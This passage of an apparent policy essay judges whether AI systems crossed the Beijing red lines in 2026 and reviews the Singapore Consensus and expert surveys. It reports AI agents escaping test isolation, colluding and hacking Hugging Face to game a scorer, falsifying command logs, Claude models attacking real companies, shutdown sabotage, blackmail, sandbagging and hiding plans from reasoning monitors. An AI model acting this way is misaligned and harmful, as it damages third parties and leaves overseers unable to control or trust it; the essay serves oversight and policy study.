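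Some AI models have probably crossed the copying half of the line, but they aren't the models the signers were most worried about. A 14-billion-parameter model that copies itself between two test machines poses little danger. A frontier model that took its own files and evaded the people trying to delete it would be dangerous, but nobody has shown a model doing that.

### Improving itself

The same line covers systems that improve themselves or build successors. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company also gives each new model a standard task of making some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in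 April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* cautions that nobody outside Anthropic has audited these figures and that the company published them days after filing to go public.

The share of code that AI systems write is a poor measure of how much of the research they do. An engineer may choose the experiment and discard a misleading result without writing any of the code. People at the laboratories still approve the work and do some of it, so AI systems have *approached* this half of the line without crossing it. If human approval alone is enough for the line to count as uncrossed, that verdict may never change, however fast the research becomes.

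### Weapons

One red line is that AI systems must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The best evidence that they might do this comes from a written task. UK AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for *viral recovery*, which means recreating a virus from its genetic material. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

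Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this 4.7-fold increase in odds as "almost five times more likely", which is a common mistake. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, to use a made-up figure, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.2, or a success rate of 54%. That is still a big improvement, but success is only 2.7 times as likely.

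A randomised trial with 153 novices tested whether mid-2025 AI models help people carry out protocols in a physical laboratory. Among those who could use AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those who had only the internet.

The trial is somewhat reassuring, but it had so few successes that the result is statistically compatible with AI either nearly tripling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. UK AISI has reported from its internal studies that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more did better. But keen participants may both use the model more and be better at laboratory work, so the second finding isn't good evidence that the model helped.

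The developers' own classifications don't establish whether a red line has been crossed either. A "High" rating for biological risk from OpenAI, or another company's equivalent, often means only that the company couldn't rule out that its model would seriously help novices.

The line also mentions the chemical weapons treaty, and there is some evidence on whether AI systems will help with chemical weapons. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" in tests where the models operated a computer. Small help is not substantial help, but Anthropic had trained these models to give none.

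On this evidence, AI systems have approached the weapons line but not crossed it. The word "design" makes that conclusion less certain, because writing a protocol is closer to designing a weapon than to building one, and the improvement in writing protocols is large. The novice trial did not test what a trained biologist could do with the same tools, although the line covers any "actors". The models in the trial are also now more than a year old.

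### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began during an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and, for this work, off the internet, but they got around both restrictions, as it describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

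The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates how dangerous AI systems are, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

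The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject a code obtained the wrong way. They hoped to find clues about the scorer on Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how a code was obtained, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

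Over two or three days, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and collected some private data and a large set of credentials. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Some noted in their reasoning that the target was outside their task but carried on. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. After 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator rights over a research cluster before the company's security staff noticed on 19 July.

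The Beijing line forbids a system that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The agents' attack on Hugging Face was certainly autonomous, because people had asked them only to break test software.

The harm is harder to assess. OpenAI described the private data taken as limited, and its summary gave no figure for Hugging Face's losses. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). A court might well find no proof of "serious financial losses".

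But the line is about ability, so the agents' restraint doesn't matter. An intruder with administrator rights and the credentials for a company's databases and cloud accounts can delete or sell what it finds there. These agents were only pursuing a better test score, which reveals very little about how much damage they could have done. On the wording, the cyberattack line is *crossed*, and this is the clearest of the five verdicts.

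The signers wrote about "an AI system", but this case involved a group of agents running on at least two models. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. A government that writes this red line into law should therefore say that it applies to groups of agents. OpenAI also later found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with the safeguards of its public ChatGPT product, including its instructions and software. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but the red line also applies to systems that companies run internally.

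### Does a misconfigured test count?

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, each involving a different model. In all three, Anthropic had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

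| Model | What happened | What it did when the targets looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
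| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That would be a decent defence against the claim that Claude crossed a red line about behaviour, at least for the runs in which it never understood that the target was real. It wouldn't cover Opus 4.7, which continued in all four of its runs after identifying the target as real in its reasoning.

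If a red line concerns what a model is able to do, incidents in misconfigured tests count fully, because a model that can break into a company by mistake can also do it on purpose. The Anthropic cases fall short of the line because of their scale. Claude used basic techniques on poorly defended systems, and the known harm was modest. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches, and METR has documented 44 incidents in which the leading companies' agents escaped from a test, fabricated results or otherwise went against what their users wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

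Attacks directed by people don't count towards this line, because it covers only what AI systems do "autonomously". That excludes the cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers criminals and other groups who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, though some of their victims may have lost more than Hugging Face did.

### Power seeking

Many of the best-known results on power seeking come from staged tests. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials run by Palisade, and that Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair in about 84% of runs of a scenario in which the engineer was about to replace it. Researchers designed the blackmail scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the 84% doesn't estimate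 how often a model would resort to blackmail in a real office. Resisting shutdown also preserves the power a system already has, whereas the Beijing red line forbids a system to "unduly increase" its power.

Anthropic also had three copies of one Claude model rewrite a shared program, each in a different programming language. The copies deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. They were seizing control, but mostly because none could finish its job while the others did theirs.

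The July attack is better evidence because nobody staged it. Some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks to gather access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group later. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little computing budget left and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing.

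This resembles what theorists have long predicted, that power will be useful to systems with quite different goals. Administrator rights over a stranger's servers are "undue" by any definition. So agents have *probably crossed* the power-seeking line, in the limited sense that they took powers nobody had given them and they had no right to.

The line on power seeking is still the hardest to judge, because the same action can be power seeking or ordinary work depending on whether it was allowed. Claude obtained credentials in the Anthropic tests much as OpenAI's agents did, but Anthropic had told it to break in and had set no limits on where to look. There is also no minimum amount of power that an AI system must gain to cross the line. Agents probably cross it every week in minor ways if gaining any permission without authorisation counts, but nothing in July came close if only lasting power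 over people or institutions does.

A study that METR did with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta falls between these two readings. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, it found that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside an AI company. That finding is limited to small deployments, and a model can have the opportunity to seek power without seeking it.

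A narrower test would be whether a system stays within its permissions. Testers can check an agent's actions against a written scope, but not against a word like "unduly". OpenAI appears to have used a similar test when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

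### Deception

To cross the deception line, a system would have to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about the other four dangers. Models have some of the skills needed to do this. The 2026 Safety Report found that they can increasingly tell tests from real use. UK AISI confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to, even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier.

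UK AISI also tried to catch models underperforming on purpose. One method examines a model's answers and reasoning, and another looks for signs of deliberate failure in its internal activity. On small models, the second method worked well at every level of difficulty. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task, partly because honest mistakes are hard to tell from deliberate ones. By late 2025, the institute had not caught any model underperforming on purpose without being told to.

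At least 20% of the July agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. In roughly 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had at least once made it look as though it had run a different command from the real one. These alterations were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, they were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. In those cases the agents also didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, which the investigators largely relied on to tell what the agents were trying to do.

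A model can also mistake a real setting for a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. A model taught to behave well whenever it thinks the stakes are real may therefore misbehave when it wrongly thinks it is in a test, and may behave well in a test only because it has recognised it as one.

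OpenAI and Anthropic misjudged their own systems in 2026, but the models didn't have to do much to mislead them. OpenAI had monitoring software that reads models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests, and Anthropic didn't discover until July that some of its tests had been open to the internet since April. To cross this line, a system must itself cause the misunderstanding, and do so consistently. No published evidence shows this, but the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "not crossed", because a system that had crossed the line would produce the same reassuring evidence as one that hadn't.

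### Who could declare a crossing?

The Beijing signers wanted regulators and international institutions to enforce the red lines. But researchers and companies announced each apparent crossing, and the companies decided how to respond.

| Apparent crossing | Who announced it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | The researchers who ran the tests | Experts disagreed about how realistic the tests were |
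| Biological assistance | Developers, about their own models | Extra safeguards at release |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | OpenAI quarantined the main model, paused some training and invited outside investigators |
| Breaches by Claude | Anthropic | It halted its cyber tests, informed PyPI and its testing partner, contacted the victims it could reach and began talks with METR about a review |

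The Oxford signers had asked for much more in 2023. CHAI quotes them as saying that crossing a red line should "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy. OpenAI's quarantine of its internal model came closest to this. The company listed no comparable step for GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had also taken part.

OpenAI (2026) stated in its first disclosure that its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review. The outside investigation was useful but narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of events between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The three investigators spent six days on the premises. They took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted records, but OpenAI could remove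 any non-public information from what they published. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They had no power to rule that a red line had been crossed, or to order any action if one had.

Whoever gets that power will need more precise wording. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" and "breaking into computer systems" as examples of red lines. By that standard, the July attack crossed a red line whether or not it caused serious losses, but the Fudan copies did not, because the researchers had authorised them. This wording reverses the verdict on the Fudan copies and removes the doubt about the July attack. If the wording stays vague until after an incident, whoever investigates the incident will decide whether it crossed a line, and in 2026 that was usually the company responsible.

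The July attack also supports the early-warning thresholds that the Venice signers proposed. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A rule that unapproved internet access stops the tests would have applied in May, provided the people who saw the access had a duty to report it. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for the alerts that the company itself judges most severe. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

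## What does the Singapore Consensus agree on, and what does it leave out?

Several verdicts on the Beijing red lines were uncertain because nobody has reliable tests for deception or power seeking. The Singapore Consensus is an agreed list of research that could produce such tests, safer ways to build AI systems, and ways to cope when those systems fail. Neither of its two editions specifies what governments should do with the results.

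### How more than a hundred people agreed on one text

To draft the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a planning committee of eight drew on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other research frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI. Every participant received the draft and could object in writing or at the meeting on 26 April 2025, and the writers revised it several times. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, went through similar rounds of comment around a meeting on 18–19 May 2026. Starting from a draft probably makes agreement easier, since anyone who dislikes a sentence has to object to get it removed.

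The Chinese contributors in 2025 came mostly from universities and research institutes, and none came from China's big technology companies. In 2026, employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei also contributed. Officials from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, the EU AI Office and India's technology ministry took part too. The 2026 list includes nobody from a US federal agency, which is a serious gap in a plan for cooperation between AI powers.

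Neither edition records a vote, so readers can't tell who objected to what. The 2026 contributors acknowledge that they don't all agree on how best to prioritise the research, which is a large exception in a document about research priorities. They identify the most urgent work in each of seven policy areas but don't rank the areas against one another. A foundation that could fund only three projects would therefore have to decide for itself which to choose from dozens described as worthwhile.

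### What changed in a year

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Summary for policymakers | None | Research priorities in seven policy areas |
| Open-weight models | Discussed under other headings | A subsection of their own |
| AI agents | Discussed under other headings | Several subsections and a companion report |
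| Likelihood of loss of control | Experts disagree widely | No statement on how far experts agree |
| Turning systems off | Entries on off-switches and corrigibility | Neither entry in the main report |
| Controls built into chips | Report what is running, or block unauthorised jobs | Report what is running |

*Corrigibility* means designing a system so that authorised people can change its goals or shut it down. The writers don't explain why they dropped it. They may have needed the space, since the companion report covers the ability to interrupt agents. But anyone trying to halt a dangerous system would need off-switches and perhaps chips that can block a job, and the 2026 main report has less on both.

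The omission of expert disagreement is harder to excuse. The 2025 Singapore Consensus quoted the Safety Report's finding that some experts consider loss of control within several years implausible, while others consider it likely. The 2026 edition refers instead to "credible fears in the scientific community" and cites no evidence that the doubters had changed their minds.

The new fourth part, on societal resilience, mostly regroups existing material. In 2025, the topic had a single paragraph at the end of the part on control. The contributors gave it its own part because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough, then moved most of the material on monitoring the wider AI industry into it.

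### Assessing the risk

Testers still can't establish the worst a model might do. In one competition that the contributors cite, people found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products. Testing is even harder when a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that its results for a Claude model could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

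Giving outside testers access to models is an easier problem to solve. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus calls for "double-blind" testing, in which the tester can't copy the model and the developer can't see the questions. This protects the developer's secrets and prevents it from training the model to pass. The document says that suitable methods are known to be possible, and that the remaining work is mostly engineering and deciding how much access each test needs.

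Section 1.4 covers loss of control. The contributors think current systems aren't capable enough to cause it, and call assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They recommend measuring precursors, such as a system's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown or improve the software around it. They also consider how people could lose control without an AI rebelling. Someone might deliberately release a highly autonomous agent, and some existing agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. Control could also pass gradually to AI systems, as the *Science* paper described.

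The summary for policymakers calls for "clear, operationalizable red lines" and refers readers to Section 1.4, but that section contains none. It does explain that a measurement of a precursor depends on the model, the software around it, the environment, the task and the budget. A usable red line would have to specify all of these. A model that accepts shutdown in a hundred short trials might resist near the end of a long task, so a rule that only forbids "resisting shutdown" would let the developer choose the easier test.

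### Building safer systems

Once a developer publishes a model's files, users can remove its safeguards by training it further. One remedy is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data. In a 2025 experiment that the contributors cite, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about biological hazards. Their model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models given other treatments after training. Methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model do worse, and the best withstand only several hundred steps of harmful training, each a small adjustment to the model.

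Filtering training data is difficult because the data come from much of the web and are in many languages. A filter that removes too much could make the model worse at legitimate biology, and each experiment may require retraining an expensive model. Researchers also don't know which other capabilities filtering would work for.

Developers can also avoid combining the three properties that, according to the Singapore Consensus, make a system hard to control: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has no autonomy. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A system with all three properties is the hardest to control, so a developer might confine an agent to a sealed environment, remove a risky area of knowledge, or use a weaker model for an easy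 job. Limiting systems in this way is as much a commercial problem as a scientific one, because customers will pay a lot for an assistant with all three.

### Who checks the checker?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. This only works if the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. In one case from the 2025 edition, a developer trained a model not to write down plans for cheating on its programming tasks, and the model learned to disguise the plans instead of giving them up. Developers therefore have to avoid training models to stop writing down worrying thoughts, even though that is the obvious response.

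People can't read everything AI systems produce, so developers use AI systems as monitors. Research on *scalable oversight* studies how a weaker supervisor, human or artificial, can control a stronger system. For instance, two strong systems might argue opposite sides of a question to help the supervisor spot flaws in their arguments. But someone also has to verify that an AI supervisor is trustworthy, and the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus says that nobody has done this.

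The Singapore Consensus also warns against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that brings no net safety benefit. Better oversight could encourage companies to build systems that are too capable for people to monitor. The warning is unusually frank for a document that asks for safety research funding.

### When prevention fails

The research on resilience assumes that some attacks and accidents will happen. For cyberattacks, it includes faster ways to repair flaws in critical infrastructure and AI tools that help defenders. For biological attacks, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which might stop an attacker who got past an AI model's safeguards.

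The same part covers AI systems that companies use internally before release. The contributors want basic measurements of how far companies have automated their research, such as how much work people still do and whether safety research is speeding up as much as other research. They also want a secure way for authorities to learn about internal systems that cross a legal threshold. The July attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in an internal test, began less than two months after the Singapore meeting.

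The companion report on agents has ten principles. The design principles are *least privilege* (an agent gets only the permissions it needs), *traceable identity* and *auditability*. Those for testing and deployment are *validated deployment*, *adversarial resilience* and *multi-agent stability*, and those for operation are *runtime assurance*, *interruptibility*, *legibility* and *human oversight*. Workable tools already exist for some of these. The contributors consider the science of multi-agent systems less mature, and this gap matters because about 700 agents joined the July attack.

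### How good is the evidence for the urgency?

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus justifies its urgency by claiming that the dangers have grown quickly. It says open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model with a dangerous skill 3 to 12 months after a closed model acquires it, so safeguards on the closed model would mostly delay access to that skill.

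The range has no citation, though the main text cites an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for a lag of "only several months". Elsewhere the contributors describe consistent gaps between agents' benchmark results and what they reliably do in practice. An open model that matches last year's closed model on a benchmark may still be worse at a long, messy task such as an attack on a company. The range is a reasonable basis for planning, but it isn't an estimate of the time until a particular weapon becomes available.

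For biological weapons, the central claim is that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of misuse. The contributors cite the developers' own evaluations and a study in which AI models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping with virology protocols. They also write that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years", but give no source. The summary doesn't mention a trial in which novices with AI help did no better in the laboratory than those with only the internet. That trial was small and used older models, but officials deciding how urgently to act should have heard about it.

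The claim that companies widely use AI to oversee AI is plausible but poorly measured. The contributors describe the use of internal AI models as "pervasive", but acknowledge that researchers still need to develop even basic metrics of automation. They also write that new models have increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This helps defenders, who can only repair flaws they know about, but attackers can also exploit each flaw until someone fixes it.

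### Would rivals really share this?

An *area of mutual interest* is safety research or information that rivals can share without giving up much competitive advantage. Both editions give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. A crash involving one company's aircraft may frighten passengers away from the other's, so both gain when either becomes safer. The contributors expect AI developers to share a similar interest in each other's safety, because a few high-profile incidents could set back AI adoption everywhere.

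The comparison is helpful but too optimistic. Boeing and Airbus come from allied countries, and governments investigate crashes whether or not the manufacturers want them to. The United States and China regard AI as a source of military power. An American official might therefore accept a slightly higher risk of accidents at home to avoid helping a Chinese laboratory, and a Chinese official might reason the same way.

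Risk thresholds are a good candidate for sharing. If a company announces which score on a hacking test it considers dangerous, its rivals learn almost nothing about how to build its model. Companies also lose fairly little by sharing test results that warn others of a danger they may soon face.

Sharing evaluation *methods* can do much more harm. Testers have to draw out a model's full ability, and a technique that does this well also makes the model more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new technique raises a model's success rate at hacking from 10% to 30%. It lets the tester measure the danger more accurately, but a rival who learns it can hack with three times the success rate. The 2025 edition acknowledged that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The 2026 edition has only a general exception for sensitive intellectual property.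 The earlier warning was better, because the danger of sharing such a technique doesn't depend on who owns it. Sharing the test questions carries a different risk, since developers could train their models on them.

Verification hardware is the weakest example. In principle, a chip produces a signed statement of who is running what, where and at what scale, and an outside party checks the signature. *Confidential computing*, which hides data even from the computer's owner, would protect company secrets. Two governments could then check each other's promises without inspecting each other's models.

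This depends on what the contributors call "trusted hardware", and rivals are unlikely to trust each other's chips. A Chinese company using American chips would have to trust that the manufacturer had not added hidden functions, and American officials would worry about Chinese chips too. The blocking function described in 2025 would increase the distrust, because a foreign government might be able to use a chip that blocks unauthorised jobs to stop a legitimate one. Rivals would give up little by sharing research on the design, but they would lose some independence by installing the result. They would have good reason to accept that loss only if they wanted an agreement that needed checking.

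Incident reporting is closest to the aviation model. A report may reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it, or help someone sue the company, but it also lets other developers check for the same fault without learning how to build a better model. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, named incident reporting among the areas where competing countries could find common ground, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). Both editions of the Consensus also list it.

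Even so, progress has been slow. On 28 October 2026, almost 18 months after the first edition came out, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was still only proposing a small incident-reporting pilot. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and then work out how to exchange information securely, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Wong also wanted to learn from governments and businesses that use the models, since their near misses may not trigger existing reporting rules. If the easiest form of sharing takes this long to organise, verification hardware will probably take much longer.

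### The price of agreement

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus exclude policy research, so the research agenda doesn't include licences, powers to halt development or deadlines. Seven members of the 2026 steering committee had co-written the *Science* paper, which asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The 2026 edition calls for "accelerated" investment but gives no figure.

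The host government would not have wanted a halt in any case. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations on 27 September 2026 that it was "too late to call for a halt", according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. He cited rivalry between the superpowers and companies' financial incentives, and suggested starting with scientific cooperation while governments disagree about the rest. However, nothing suggests that Singapore removed stronger proposals from the text.

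Leaving policy out allowed the organisers to bring American and Chinese companies into the same process. More than a hundred people met to agree on research priorities, but the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus suggests that research may not be the main bottleneck. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". It gives the example of child safety, where it considers the science fairly mature and the main obstacle to be getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily strip out.

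The Singapore Consensus makes one fairly concrete request of policymakers, which is to establish ways for frontier developers to report more of what they know. It presents this as help for researchers, who can't study incidents that companies don't disclose. The request is also a policy recommendation, regardless of the document's stated scope.

### What a research agenda can't decide

People who draw a red line decide in advance what they will do if a danger appears, while people who write a research agenda try to find out whether the danger exists and leave that decision for later.

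Research is only useful for a decision if the results could change that decision. If a government would let a company release a model regardless of how it did on a self-replication test, a more accurate test wouldn't improve the decision. A red line makes the result matter by attaching a consequence to it. But red lines depend on research just as much, because a regulator can't enforce a ban on "undue" power seeking until someone works out how to measure it.

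A research agenda also carries a risk that its supporters rarely mention, which is that the evidence could get worse while governments wait for it. The 2026 edition reports that models' growing ability to recognise tests is already making the results less trustworthy. If that trend outpaces the research, a government that waits three years could know less about the newest models than it knows about today's. That would undercut the usual case for studying a problem before regulating it, which assumes that evidence improves with time. Governments therefore have good reason to fund work on testing quickly, but little reason to postpone every decision until that work is finished.

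It is hard to tell how much money the Singapore Consensus has attracted. Its second edition names no grant programme or budget that grew out of the first, and says that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. The Singapore and Korean safety institutes jointly tested whether AI agents could do routine office tasks without leaking data, according to the Singapore institute's web page for the 2026 edition. This work is useful, but the two governments are on good terms and might well have done it without the Consensus. A joint test by American and Chinese institutes would be much better evidence that rivals will share safety research.

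## How far do AI scientists agree, and should policy wait for better evidence?

The word "consensus" is in the titles of the Singapore research agenda and of the Beijing and Venice statements, where it means that the people who wrote or signed each text agreed with one another. Advocates often make the broader claim that AI scientists in general agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, claims "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Part of its evidence is a 2023 survey in which a minority of researchers (38%) gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

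Signatures are a poor guide to how widely a view is held. People sign because they agree, or organisers invite them because they are likely to agree, and readers rarely learn how many others declined. Self-selected groups can hold very different views from the wider field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that people who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average before it began. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. The polls were more than two years apart and the wording differed slightly, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

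### What would a scientific consensus require?

Climate scientists have a procedure for establishing how far they agree. For reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau chooses the authors. The authors assess published research instead of reporting their own opinions. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the authors have to consider every comment. Government delegates then work with the scientists to approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

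IPCC authors also state how confident they are in their main findings, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Where they can, they use terms with defined probabilities, such as "likely" for at least 66%. The Beijing signers gave no such ratings, so readers can't tell whether they were surer about the danger of AI-designed weapons than about power seeking.

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to the IPCC's model, but governments don't approve its text, so a minister can ignore a finding without contradicting anything the government has accepted. The IPCC's method would be hard to copy in full because its reports come out in cycles of five to seven years, and AI changes far too quickly for that. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, take charge of building consensus, using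 lessons from the IPCC. That would bring in many researchers who never sign open letters, though AI companies sponsor the conference and employ many of the people who publish there.

### What the surveys found

Surveys avoid part of the problem with signatures, because the organisers decide whom to ask. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known series since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted.

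AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

Two other groups surveyed panels of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can usually revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly.

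| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Researchers from the sample of 1,580 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
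| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 international experts | Chance that each of 24 risks leads to catastrophe within five years, for example over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |

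The median answer to the AI Impacts question doubled in about a year, but this exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%.

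AI Impacts used three versions of the question to check whether the wording mattered. Across all three, 51% of respondents in December 2024 gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave them at least a 25% chance.

The forecasting panel's numbers aren't directly comparable with these because they don't cover the same outcomes. AI Impacts would count AI systems permanently taking power without killing anyone, which the panel wouldn't, and only the panel would count a disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest free.

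The Delphi results are hard to reconcile with the panel's. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The forecasting panel gave at most a 25% chance by 2031 to a milder event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Either the 18 risks overlap heavily or the two groups of experts disagree widely. Either way, it would be unwise to base a law on any one of these percentages.

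### Would the other 90% have answered differently?

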